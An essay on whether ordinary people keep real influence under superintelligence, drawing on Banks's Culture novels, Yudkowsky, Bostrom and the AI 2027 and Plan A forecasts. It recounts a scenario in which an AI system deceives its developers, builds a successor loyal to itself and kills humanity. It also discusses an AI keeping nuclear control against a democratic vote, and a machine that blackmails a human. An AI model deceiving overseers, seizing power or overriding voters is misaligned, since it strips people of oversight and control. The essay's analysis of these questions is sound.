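Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people who live in comfort among superintelligent machines called Minds. The Minds run the starships, and The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* explains that they also govern the artificial worlds where most people live. Because the Minds are mostly kind and nobody has to work, Banks could not give his heroes ordinary problems. He usually sends them outside the Culture to work for a section called Contact or for its secret service, Special Circumstances.

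*The Player of Games* (1988) shows best what such a job amounts to. Jernau Gurgeh is one of the Culture's greatest game players. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes his life as one of academic luxury, but he is bored. When a drone (a small intelligent machine) offers to help him cheat in a match, he gives in. The drone then blackmails him into accepting Contact's offer to travel to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its officials, and even its emperor, through a very complicated game.

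Gurgeh plays far better than anyone there expects. When he is losing an important match and has almost given up, another drone shows him the slums of the capital and the torture that its rulers watch for entertainment. He goes back and wins. He eventually beats the Emperor, who tries to kill everyone present and dies, and the Empire falls apart. The drone then reveals to Gurgeh that, before the last match, it had told the Emperor that the Culture would take over the Empire if Gurgeh won and stay away if he lost. It doesn't know whether the Culture would have kept its word. On the last page, readers learn that this drone was also the blackmailer.

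The outcome depended on Gurgeh's skill. The Empire looks down on thinking machines and would hardly have let a Mind enter the contest, and a worse player would have lost. But he had no say in the plan, and what he wanted made little difference to the result. He wanted to win a game, while Special Circumstances wanted to bring down an empire, hid this from him, and worked on his feelings whenever they got in the way. If he had wanted the Empire to survive, Special Circumstances would presumably have looked for someone else.

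### Banks's defence

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) set out why he thought such a society could be a good one. He admits that the machines have little need for people, and describes the status of humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He also thinks that people hate feeling useless as much as they hate feeling exploited. Factories in the Culture can run without supervision, so people supervise them only as much as they like. The great majority of people never work for Contact, but its good deeds let them feel "vicariously useful".

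Banks defends staged work, but he also describes a political system for the Culture. Anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time, everyone affected may take part, and a Mind gets one vote like everybody else. When the Culture faced a war with a species called the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against it declared themselves neutral and left, and many never fully came back. Banks thinks life in space makes this possible, because a ship that can feed and power itself is hard to coerce.

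He adds a subtler kind of influence, which people can have without winning an argument or holding office. People in the Culture can change sex at will over about a year. If society treated one sex better, more and more people would switch to it, and everyone could see that something was wrong. Likewise, if most people chose to spend their lives on drugs, that would be a sign that ordinary life needed improving.

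These would be real forms of influence if the Minds respond to them, but the essay itself contains reasons for doubt. A Mind has one vote, but on a typical world it also runs the communications network where people debate, and then carries out the result. Banks writes that on starships even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. A habitat that leaves the Culture takes its own Mind along, so the people who leave with it remain just as dependent on machines. Banks also says that the failed planned economies of our own world lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of their citizens. Participation in the Culture may well be continual, but it is hard to find a case where it is decisive against the wishes of the Minds.

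The arrangement depends on the Minds' character. Other AI systems design them to enjoy living and to want to understand things, and Banks expects such beings to find a varied galaxy more interesting than a uniform one. This is appealing, but the Minds could find people very interesting without ever giving them a say in decisions.

### Is the problem the Minds themselves?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has a problem even if no Mind misbehaves. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares it to Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, four children help the lion Aslan to defeat a witch, but Aslan gathers the army and beats her, and the children make little difference. Yudkowsky concludes that the Minds are the Culture's problem, as Aslan is Narnia's, because they have taken over as the main characters. He thinks giving people "cute little roles that any Mind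 could do better in a flash" does not make up for this.

He asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds, and expects most would prefer it. He would like existing people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that suits them, and decide along the way what sort of galaxy to make. A superintelligence might still be necessary at the start, but he argues for building one that isn't conscious, so that it wouldn't be a new kind of person with a role of its own.

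One reader replied that among six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and soon overshadow everyone else. Another thought that people need the Minds to protect them from human conquerors. A superintelligence without consciousness might not replace people as the main characters, but it could have just as much power. How much people decided for themselves would depend on how much its builders had told it to leave alone, so the builders would have made the most important decision in the story before anyone else was involved.

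Yudkowsky's criticism of the jobs Banks gives his human characters is persuasive, but it has less force against their votes, which Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and it would still count if a computer could choose better. People could therefore, in principle, keep the final say even if nobody needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that institutions tend to stop listening to people they don't need. Banks has to assume that the Minds are an exception and will remain one for thousands of years.

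### People who change to keep up

In some stories, people become more intelligent too. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family. Manfred Macx keeps so much of his memory in a pair of computerised glasses that he hardly knows who he is when a thief takes them. His daughter Amber sends a copy of her mind to another star. When the copy gets back, artificial minds are taking the inner planets apart to build computers. Human minds can't take part in their economy, and people who alter themselves enough to join it stop being recognisably human. The rest retreat to the outer solar system, where they hold elections about what to do next. The family's robot cat has meanwhile become cleverer than any of them and has manipulated them for years.

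Greg Egan is more hopeful in *Diaspora* (1997). By the thirtieth century, most people live as software. Two of them borrow robot bodies and visit the remaining flesh-and-blood people to warn them that two stars are about to collide and the radiation will ruin the Earth. They offer to upload anyone who wishes, but many listeners suspect a trick. Egan's software people can redesign their own minds, but nothing in the novel is vastly more intelligent than they are, so readers can follow their arguments and their decisions count.

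This works only if intelligence has a ceiling that a person can reach with enough help. Vinge's example of the dog suggests that it has no ceiling, or a very high one. Nobody knows whether a reachable ceiling exists, and the answer also matters a great deal for Yudkowsky's proposal.

Even if people could keep up, it isn't clear who would have the influence. Vinge thought a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while a mind that did grow might have little fellow feeling left for the person it used to be. He had hoped that enhancing people would prove safer than building AI, but a colleague pointed out that it could create a sinister elite, and he conceded that humans evolved through a long history of deadly competition. His best case for people who chose to stay as they were was kind treatment, perhaps including "the appearance of being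 masters of godlike slaves", but not actual control.

### Which of these stories do people know?

These patterns recur well beyond the famous examples. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted them into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for a life free of work and fear becoming obsolete. They hope for power over others and fear that the machines will rise against them. Whether the hope or the fear comes true in a story depends on whether people stay in control. Forster and Williamson both describe ease turning into obsolescence, while Stross's novel is closer to another pair, in which people who want to live for ever lose their identity. The survey doesn't count how many works fall into each category, so it can't show which pattern is the most common.

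*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, measured how well the public knew these eight stories. It surveyed 1,078 people in the UK several years before ChatGPT was released.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
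| Become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make us prefer machines to people (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let us live for ever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

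More people had heard that AI might make humans unnecessary than had heard that it might overpower them, which is surprising given how many films show AI overpowering people. The researchers admit that their wording made the result a little less clear, because the question about obsolescence also mentioned relationships and socialising.

Of the respondents, 61.8% also said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. Some said that companies would go ahead regardless, or that nobody would ask them. One person wrote, "How does the average person influence the future at all". They seem to have been thinking about governments and businesses that already ignored them, rather than about science fiction. When 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned any fiction.

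### Why drama may be a poor guide

Dihal gives a good reason not to take these stories as predictions. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she says of the rules that keep Asimov's robots obedient: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Writers choose situations in which something goes wrong. Some water boards consult the public and then do what the public wants, but hardly anyone writes thrillers about them. So a shortage of novels about people sharing power sensibly with superintelligence would not be surprising, even if sharing power that way were easy.

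Fiction also leaves out most of the public's influence, because a novel needs one person whose choice matters and the public's influence is nearly always collective. If a whole country voted on whether to let machines redesign its children's minds, and the machines respected the result, a novelist who followed any one voter could show only that person filling in a ballot.

Stories can also exaggerate how much influence people have. Paul Atreides has far more than any real person could expect, and film heroes regularly defeat machines that should have quickly outwitted them.

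The stories are more useful as thought experiments. An author can stipulate anything, so the stories show what each author had to stipulate before a human choice could change the outcome. Herbert needed a ban that lasted for thousands of years, Vinge a new law of physics, and Egan a limit on how clever anything can be. Banks used none of these, and the player he sent to bring down an empire was carrying out someone else's plan. A handful of novels can't prove that no better arrangement exists, especially as their authors were trying to write a good plot rather than design a system of government. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* are a fairer test, because a forecaster doesn't have to give any person a decisive role.

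## Why do serious forecasts and plans run into the same difficulty?

A forecast doesn't need a main character, so it can describe what happens to a whole electorate. The most detailed descriptions of the arrival of superintelligence come from one small team around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Their first scenario described what they thought was likely, and their second describes what they would prefer.

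Ordinary people can have one of three roles in such a scenario. They decide an outcome if it would have been different had most of them wanted something else. They ratify it if they formally approve what others have already settled. Otherwise they receive it, whether or not they like it.

### One committee, two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined an American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to build better ones. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for any particular ending. The first ending was grim, so they wrote a more hopeful alternative from roughly the same starting point.

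The endings diverge at a single decision in late 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and someone leaks this to the press. The public is furious, and the government responds by putting its own officials alongside company executives on a committee that oversees OpenBrain. Ordinary people achieve little more than this in the story. The committee alone then decides whether to keep using Agent-4.

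In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and this successor is so useful and persuasive that the government gives it more and more authority. The successor makes a sham peace with China's AI, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Some years later, the AI still gets approval for everything it does, but from bioengineered creatures that look a little like people instead of from humans. They sit in something like offices, read reports on what the AI is doing and excitedly approve all of it.

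In the "slowdown" ending, the committee reins in Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and returns to systems whose reasoning people can read. It eventually gets a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. America prevails over China, medicine advances enormously, and people who lose their jobs are well provided for. Elections continue, but their results count only as far as the committee allows, because it commands the superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, summarizes the first as predicting "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

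The public fares far better in one ending than in the other, but it has about the same influence in both. By Bales's definition, humanity keeps control in the slowdown ending because humans direct events, even though very few of them do.

### From the treaty to the dividend

The second scenario, usually called Plan A, came out on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its central demand, a delay of superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends the policies and predicts their consequences. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave a 5–20% chance that governments would adopt Plan A or something like it, and a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they did. On his estimates, the chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe is about 4–17%.

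| Date | What happens | Who acts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree not to race | Two governments | receives |
| From 2029 | Inspectors track an estimated 98.5% of AI chips | Governments and chip companies | receives |
| Early 2030s | A ceiling on AI abilities rises in steps | Two governments | receives |
| 2033 | A citizens' dividend begins | Voters, with AI advice | decides, or perhaps ratifies |
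| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts | Governments | receives |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work | Companies | receives |
| 2040 | AI takes over the "sovereignty layer" of government | Governments | ratifies at most |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the steps. Its writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the first scenario and contributed some text to the second. In the story, the American government realises that it can't slow AI down alone without letting China overtake it, so it proposes joint regulation. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

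Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in very large data centres, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The two governments then move the chips to licensed sites, where each can see what the other is doing.

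The remaining 1.5% of chips explain much of the later timetable. A secret project with all of them would have about one chip for every 66 at the licensed sites. The team estimates such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage, so the deal can't safely last for ever. Arms control treaties also tend to lapse, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. The two governments therefore let AI improve under a ceiling they raise together, and everyone in the world can use the results.

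Voters elect the president who proposes the deal, but the story can't show that their choice mattered. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices by stipulation, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, so the voters can't elect the wrong candidate. This holds even though AI is a campaign issue. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a passage in which both presidential candidates keep being asked about AI and try out increasingly dramatic ideas.

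Voters come closest to deciding something in 2033, when AI will soon be able to do most white-collar jobs and they respond with a dividend tied to the growth of computing power. It starts at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices, which is the equivalent of doubling every four months. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast that interviewed two of the scenario's authors, describes a dividend of $1 million a year that becomes $10 million by 2040. The exact amounts matter little here, since even $25,000 a year would keep most people out of poverty if prices fell as far as they do in the scenario.

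The timing matters more. In 2033 many voters presumably still have jobs, so they can strike as well as vote. By 2037, according to Kokotajlo, 92% of Americans have no job, so they can't strike. If they then wanted a larger dividend or a different sort of society, they could only vote and rely on the habit of respecting votes.

Like the minutes of the town council, the scenario describes only one set of wishes and one result, so it is also unclear what would have happened if voters had wanted something other than money. If they had preferred to keep their jobs, automation would have needed to be slower, and its pace depends on a ceiling that two governments negotiate.

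### Voters with very good advisers

A government that has the technology to solve most problems still needs the will to use it. In Plan A, that will comes from AI, as today's forecasting tools develop into a range of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult before deciding. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, is that trustworthy AI systems will convincingly explain why a policy would go well and why the alternatives lead to mass poverty or worse.

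This may be a great improvement on how people choose policies now. But voters in 2033 would have much the same conversation with their advisers as the committee the same team described earlier, which stopped raising objections because its AI always explained them away. Unlike the committee's AI, the voters' advisers are honest, but voters can't establish that by listening to them.

Plan A gives them some other evidence. Companies must publish how they train their models, including the values they try to instil. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the ingredients label on food. Dozens of companies in several countries also reach the same level, so a voter can ask a rival company's adviser, and outside researchers can check how both advisers were made. This is much better protection than the committee had, and it would reveal an adviser that one company had secretly biased. It would help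 less if all the advisers had learned the same mistaken idea of what people want.

Speed is another problem. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems that think 100 times as fast as people, so the four years between presidential elections would be like 400 years to them. When Rodriguez and Cox asked whether people could keep up, he answered that people's own pace would limit social change, though their AI assistants would speed it up. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ones to form around ideas that AI systems discovered. People would still have politics, probably a lot of it, but an election in 2036 would choose the government for the whole period in which AI did most of the work on alignment and society changed beyond recognition.

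Humans keep a way to stop the machines during these years. Under Plan A, governments would destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down, so that nobody could use them to race faster than before. For this reason, some American data centres end up in Mongolia. But only governments can make this threat, and they make it against each other. Ordinary people who thought the whole project had gone too far could not use it, whether they lived in California or Mongolia.

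### The sovereignty layer and the policy layer

By 2040 the governments are confident that their AI systems are fully aligned, and they give the systems what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes control of the nuclear missiles. Humans keep the policy layer, so the American president and China's leader still make the day-to-day decisions. If somebody attempts a coup or wants to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI refuses to cooperate. The argument for the transfer is that the remaining dangers, such as broken treaties, secret projects and nuclear war, all come from people.

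AI that refused to take part in a coup could protect the public, even if voters had lost nearly all their leverage. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd today has to worry that they might refuse. Robots that obeyed every order would remove that worry. If the AI refused instead, a president who lost an election and tried to stay in office would be unable to use the country's most dangerous weapons.

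The difficulty comes when the public and the AI disagree about which layer a decision belongs to. Suppose that in 2044, 70% of Americans want to return control of the missiles to human officers, and Congress votes for it. The public still decides if the AI treats this as policy and hands over the codes. But if the AI treats the vote as a threat to the arrangement that keeps people safe, it keeps the missiles, and even a 99% majority couldn't change that. The same dispute could arise if a country voted to leave the treaty or shut down its most capable AI systems. In federal states, courts settle disputes about who may decide what, but governments choose the judges and can eventually replace them.

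Most people may never want to do anything the AI would block, in which case the transfer would change few outcomes. They could go on deciding about taxes, schools and hospitals for as long as the policy layer lasted. Their influence would be large, but it would depend on AI systems continuing to leave those decisions to humans.

The scenario gives less detail on how people come to agree to the transfer. In its chapter titles, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and 2040 is "Passing the Torch to AIs". People could hold a referendum in those two years, but that is a short campaign for a decision that may be permanent. Whether they should agree at all is a separate dispute.

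The date is less firm than the title suggests. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Alexander adds that the AI systems start building superintelligence soon after the transfer only because this makes a better story, and that people should give the systems until 2100 if the systems ask for it. In both cases, though, someone other than the public judges whether it is time to proceed.

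### A galaxy of one's own

Most plans stop at about this point. Plan A also has an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. According to Alexander, the team left them out of the main text because policymakers in Washington might find them too strange. In this material, national delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty about the rest of the universe. People receive claims to parts of it, which they can sell, and some basic rules apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture.

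This gives individuals more to decide than anything else in the scenario. Someone who owned a galaxy could fill it with gardens, and her neighbour could leave his empty. But each owner would decide only for their own property, and they would no longer decide together as a public.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the claims would not stay evenly spread, because wealthy people would buy them with assets on Earth. Today's distribution of wealth would then become permanent on a cosmic scale. The poor would still be rich by the standards of 2026, and the epilogue treats the inequality as tolerable. The essay disagrees because people with more energy could live longer. A person with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. It compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation after the fall of the Soviet Union, when citizens received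 vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people had gained control.

One reply in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* is that there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That is true if people understand what they own, but the Russian example suggests that many would sell for very little. The essay itself proposes either banning all sales, as most countries ban people from selling their organs, or distributing most of space in later rounds. These rules would preserve people's stakes much better than free sale, but something would have to enforce them for billions of years.

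The space supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry an enforcer, a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. The nightwatchman would keep overwhelming force in its star system, and would also prevent colonists from creating vast amounts of suffering or using some physical process to destroy the universe. Within those limits, colonists could govern themselves as they pleased. This arrangement would repeat the sovereignty layer in every inhabited star system.

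Forethought wants people to be able to change the nightwatchmen's rules, perhaps by a vote of everyone. If voters lived as far away as the Andromeda galaxy, a vote would take about five million years, because light takes about 2.5 million years to travel each way. Forethought accepts that its proposal would lock in a form of government, and would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

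A reader of the epilogue asked why the delegates didn't have their AI assistants work out what an ideal civilisation would look like before negotiating. One of the epilogue's authors replied that using AI to solve such problems was basically right, and that in practice people should "mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". The team had described treaties and claims because it wanted something more concrete than a handover. So the part of the scenario in which people have most to decide illustrates what the AI might come up with, and isn't a recommendation for what people should do.

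### Hopeful about Washington, wary of Beijing

The AI Futures Project invited criticism. It paid a consultant to find faults in the drafts, then asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections alongside the scenario.

The first problem was that Plan A mixes a recommendation with a forecast. Readers can't tell whether it proposes a handover in 2040 because that is desirable, because it is the best realistic outcome, or because it would be easy to defend. The consultant preferred a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to this one in time. The consultant also thought the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI had there, but under Plan A international regulators would in effect decide for them. The consultant wanted to remove the dates after the treaty, since the pace ought to depend on things like how citizens vote.

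The second objection was that the scenario is optimistic about the wrong things. It assumes that America becomes wise, yet relations with China remain so bad that only a fully verified treaty will do. The consultant expected that, well before superintelligence, AI would cause enough trouble inside both countries to make their leaders cautious. A treaty would also be sturdier if it rested on laws each country already had, whereas one imposed from the top could help a government consolidate power at home.

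Finally, the consultant doubted that AI's abilities would rise so sharply, because AI had done far better on tests than in practice and had not yet transformed politics, science or office work.

Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with all the criticisms except the last. He pointed to his record of forecasts since 2021, to AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he predicted, and to the use of AI to speed up AI research, which he considered perhaps the most important effect. Events since July, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research, support him on this point. It is no longer true that AI has had little effect on science, though these events don't show that a sudden jump to superintelligence will follow.

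On China, he moved partway towards the consultant's position. Later in July he told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. This would also give the public a larger role, because legislators who pass a domestic law have to face voters, most of whom still have jobs in 2026, whereas two governments can settle a treaty in private.

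The objection about consent has been answered less fully. A longer pause would give people more time to understand the transfer, but it wouldn't give them a way to refuse it.

Other readers found the politics implausibly tidy. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wondered why the American government never takes over the AI companies, which could be popular with voters. Another, in the thread on the AI Futures Project's scenario, imagined an American agency trying to slow AI down with 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because a data centre in the ocean is harming the fish. An Indian company then publishes a technique that seems to make its models cleverer, but without quite enough detail for anyone to check. By the time the agency raises this with India, the president is due to speak at a conference about the fish, and competitors have already copied the technique.

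The counter-story is funny, but it also gives the public a larger role than the official one does. People write to the agency, join it, and pull it towards what they care about. Their influence makes the plan work worse, so anyone who wants to write a successful plan has a reason to leave them out.

### A contest that banned bad endings

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes. Entries had to be set in 2045, in a world where artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, the future looked bright, and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. Each team wrote a timeline of how this world had come about, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to questions, including how its world had kept AI safe.

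People can evidently invent such worlds if they have to, and some of the winners gave ordinary people a part in them. *Computing Counsel* imagined AI advisers that helped people make better decisions, much as Plan A does. *Digital Nations* imagined states without territory, which people could join from anywhere. If those states competed for members, people would have leverage because they could leave, but their leaving might not matter to a state whose income came from AI.

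The rules also assumed solutions to some of the hardest problems. They ruled out wars and required a steady, if uneasy, balance of power between the United States, the European Union and China. A team could explain that balance, but it didn't have to show that anything would preserve it. The short stories could make life in 2045 attractive, but a story about a single day shows little of how a population gets its government to change course. The contest is better evidence that people want such a future than that they know how to get there.

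### Why the public drops out

The public is absent partly because of how people build models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines when a pause like Plan A's would hold. It models one leading power and one follower, and calculates how long the follower would need to catch up. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves the follower with less catching up to do later. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make cooperation last longer. This is a sensible way to test a treaty, but "the United States" in such a model has one set of interests and makes one choice, so nobody can vary the public's wishes separately.

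Scenario writers do something similar in prose, partly because of who reads them. US Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels wrote five scenarios to identify decision points for policymakers. A document meant to help officials decide naturally consists of decisions that officials make. The public then appears as a source of pressure on officials, or as the people whose lives officials improve.

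Plans also have to assume that somebody will choose well, just as a bridge designer reasonably assumes that the builders will follow the drawings. But voters with real influence could reject the plan, and a scenario that took their influence seriously would need a branch in which they did. The AI Futures Project's first scenario branches at a committee's decision, and the group compares Plan A with four alternatives, which correspond to the main ways the US could respond. An election could serve equally well as a branching point. Each party's voters would want something different from AI, and the scenario would have to show that the two results led to different worlds in 2045. If they didn't, readers would see that the voters had no real influence.

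A deeper cause lies in how people measure a good decision. Take the councillors and their AI, who chose well 70% and 95% of the time, and suppose that a good choice is worth 100 points and a bad one nothing. Let *s* be the value, in the same points, of the public having decided for itself. Then

net value of letting people decide = 100 × (0.70 − 0.95) + *s* = *s* − 25

Most models do not include *s*. Without it, human influence is worth minus 25 points, so the best policy is always to remove human influence. Designing cleverer institutions will not change that conclusion, because it follows from what the model includes.

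If *s* is greater than zero, the answer depends on the decision. People might put it at 5 for the thickness of a bridge's cables and at 40 for how their children grow up, so they would leave the cables to the AI and keep making the decisions about schools themselves. They would do the same even if the AI were perfect and chose well every time, because letting people decide would then lose 30 points instead of 25, which is still less than 40. The loss could be much larger, however, if the AI also found options that people would never have thought of, because there would then be far more than 100 points to lose. The formula doesn't determine who sets *s*, and a planner who sets it to zero has already made the decision for everyone.

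Forecasters also run into Vinge's wall, as novelists do, when they try to describe what comes after a transfer of power. The slowdown ending stops soon after the superintelligence starts to transform the world, and Plan A's main text stops in 2040. The epilogue tries to go further, but one of its authors concedes that the team should have thought harder about how AI would become wise enough to be trusted with such questions. Stopping early leaves out the years in which the public would find out whether it still had a say. An election in 2041 would probably look normal, because the AI would have had little reason to overrule anyone yet.

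None of this proves that the public must become powerless. The two most detailed scenarios share most of their authors, and *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) notes that nobody has worked out a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Larsen, its lead author, would like to see many competing plans. A useful rival would keep everything *Plan A* says about chips and treaties but suppose that voters in 2036 want something *Plan A*'s authors don't. It would then have to explain who stopped the machines when the voters asked, and how.

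## Can a life have stakes when nothing depends on one's work?

Voters with the power to stop the machines would have a say in where society went, but they would use it on only a few days of their lives and would still need something to do on the others. A farmer with no say in her government may eat or go hungry depending on when she plants, so her choices matter a great deal to her. If machines fed her regardless of what she did, she would be safer, but nothing would depend on her planting.

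In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if nothing depended on one's work. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Everyone is rich and healthy, and people can redesign their own minds.

### From jobs to gardening

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy and thinks people could cope with it. Aristocrats, pensioners and children have lived without paid work, and a culture could teach people to enjoy free time. He worries more about deep redundancy, because it would make human effort unnecessary in free time too.

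He takes an ordinary activity, asks why people do it, and then asks whether a machine could provide the same benefit more directly. People exercise partly to stay fit, but tiny machines in the body could keep them fit without exercise. They study to acquire a skill, but direct changes to the brain could provide it without practice. They shop to find things they like, but an AI system that knew their tastes could choose better. Chace adds gardening and collecting antiques to the pastimes that might come to feel pointless.

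Bostrom applies the argument to parenting too. The Independent quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could build "a perfect parent substitute", so that parents who looked after their child themselves would slightly harm the child. But the same article gives a child's drawing as an exception, because even if a machine could draw a better horse, the parents want the one their daughter drew.

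The exception matters because it applies to many other activities. Take what a person has at stake in doing something for somebody else to be

stakes = how things go if she does it − how they go if she doesn't

Suppose a woman cooks for her elderly father. His week scores 60 points out of 100 if she cooks and 20 if she doesn't, so she has 40 points at stake. Then he gets a robot cook, which raises his week to 70 without her. If he cares only about the food, her cooking instead of the robot makes his week 10 points worse. But if her company is worth 25 points to him, his week scores 85 when she visits and cooks, 95 when she visits and lets the robot cook, and 70 when she stays at home. Her visits still matter, but her cooking no longer does unless he values the food more because she made it.

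If people can redesign their minds, they could remove the feeling of uselessness. A bored woman could have her brain altered so that she found counting blades of grass delightful. She would no longer be bored, but nothing would depend on how many blades she counted.

### Golf, graves and promises

Some purposes survive this argument because they require people to do the task themselves. Golfers want to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in is no help. Bostrom thinks people could create many artificial purposes of this kind, and could make them binding by agreeing on rules with others or even by altering their brains so that they care more about the goal.

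Other purposes arise from relationships, traditions and commitments that people already have. A widow who promised to tend her husband's grave herself can't keep the promise by sending a robot. A village that has sung the same songs every winter for 300 years may want its own people to keep singing them, however well machines sing. According to the Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's possible sources of meaning range from pure pleasure to "social entanglement", and the latter covers many of these purposes.

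These purposes depend on what other people want, so they are less secure than they look. The daughter's 25 points would shrink if her father came to prefer a robot that was never tired or in a hurry. One reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that the book surveys possible answers but leaves its main question open. That seems fair. Bostrom makes a good case that a redundant person would have some purposes left, but it is much harder to say whether they would be enough for a whole life.

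### Does a challenge need real consequences?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the superintelligent machines in Banks's Culture novels had pushed people out of their own story. In 2008 and 2009 he wrote Fun Theory, a series of essays about what a good future would be like to live in. He argues that making life easier isn't always an improvement, just as a video game would be worse if pressing one button won it. He thinks people should get rid of drudgery to make room for better challenges, and that they value how they reach a goal as well as the goal itself and the pleasure of having it.

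Yudkowsky thinks a life of invented games would still lack something, because a challenge should have real consequences. He would prefer a superintelligence that improved the background conditions of life and then left people to manage for themselves, so that what happened to them was largely their own doing.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more relaxed about this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks it is probably a mistake to consider a task meaningless just because an AI system could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming, video games and trying to cycle faster up a mountain, none of which has any economic value. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project. In his view, how people would support themselves is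 a harder problem than how they would find meaning.

Romero (2026) replies in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that games and strolls may not be enough for people whose lives revolve around intellectual work.

Amodei's examples show that people don't mind being outperformed, but being unnecessary is different. A woman who runs up a mountain for pleasure doesn't care that a helicopter is faster. If she is carrying medicine to a village at the top and learns on arrival that a helicopter delivered it the day before, she may feel that she wasted the day, even though she ran the same distance. People could still do things for pleasure, but AI would end nearly all the work that others need them to do.

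A life can have stakes without the threat of hunger or death. Friendship is a better reply to Yudkowsky than cycling is, because it has real consequences without being necessary for anything else. Someone who betrays a friend can lose her for good, and no machine can replace that particular friendship. Even chess players can be miserable for weeks after losing nothing but a title.

Stakes require that people can lose something. An AI system that prevented every quarrel, or took away people's hammers as Jack Williamson's fictional humanoids did, would remove the stakes from private life too. So even private stakes depend partly on who sets the system's rules.

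### A village without a factory

A job supplies income, a recognised place in society, and tasks that somebody wants done. Advanced AI might take away all three, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky are mainly concerned with the tasks. Studies of people who stop working are useful here only if they separate the effect of losing the tasks from the effects of losing income and social position.

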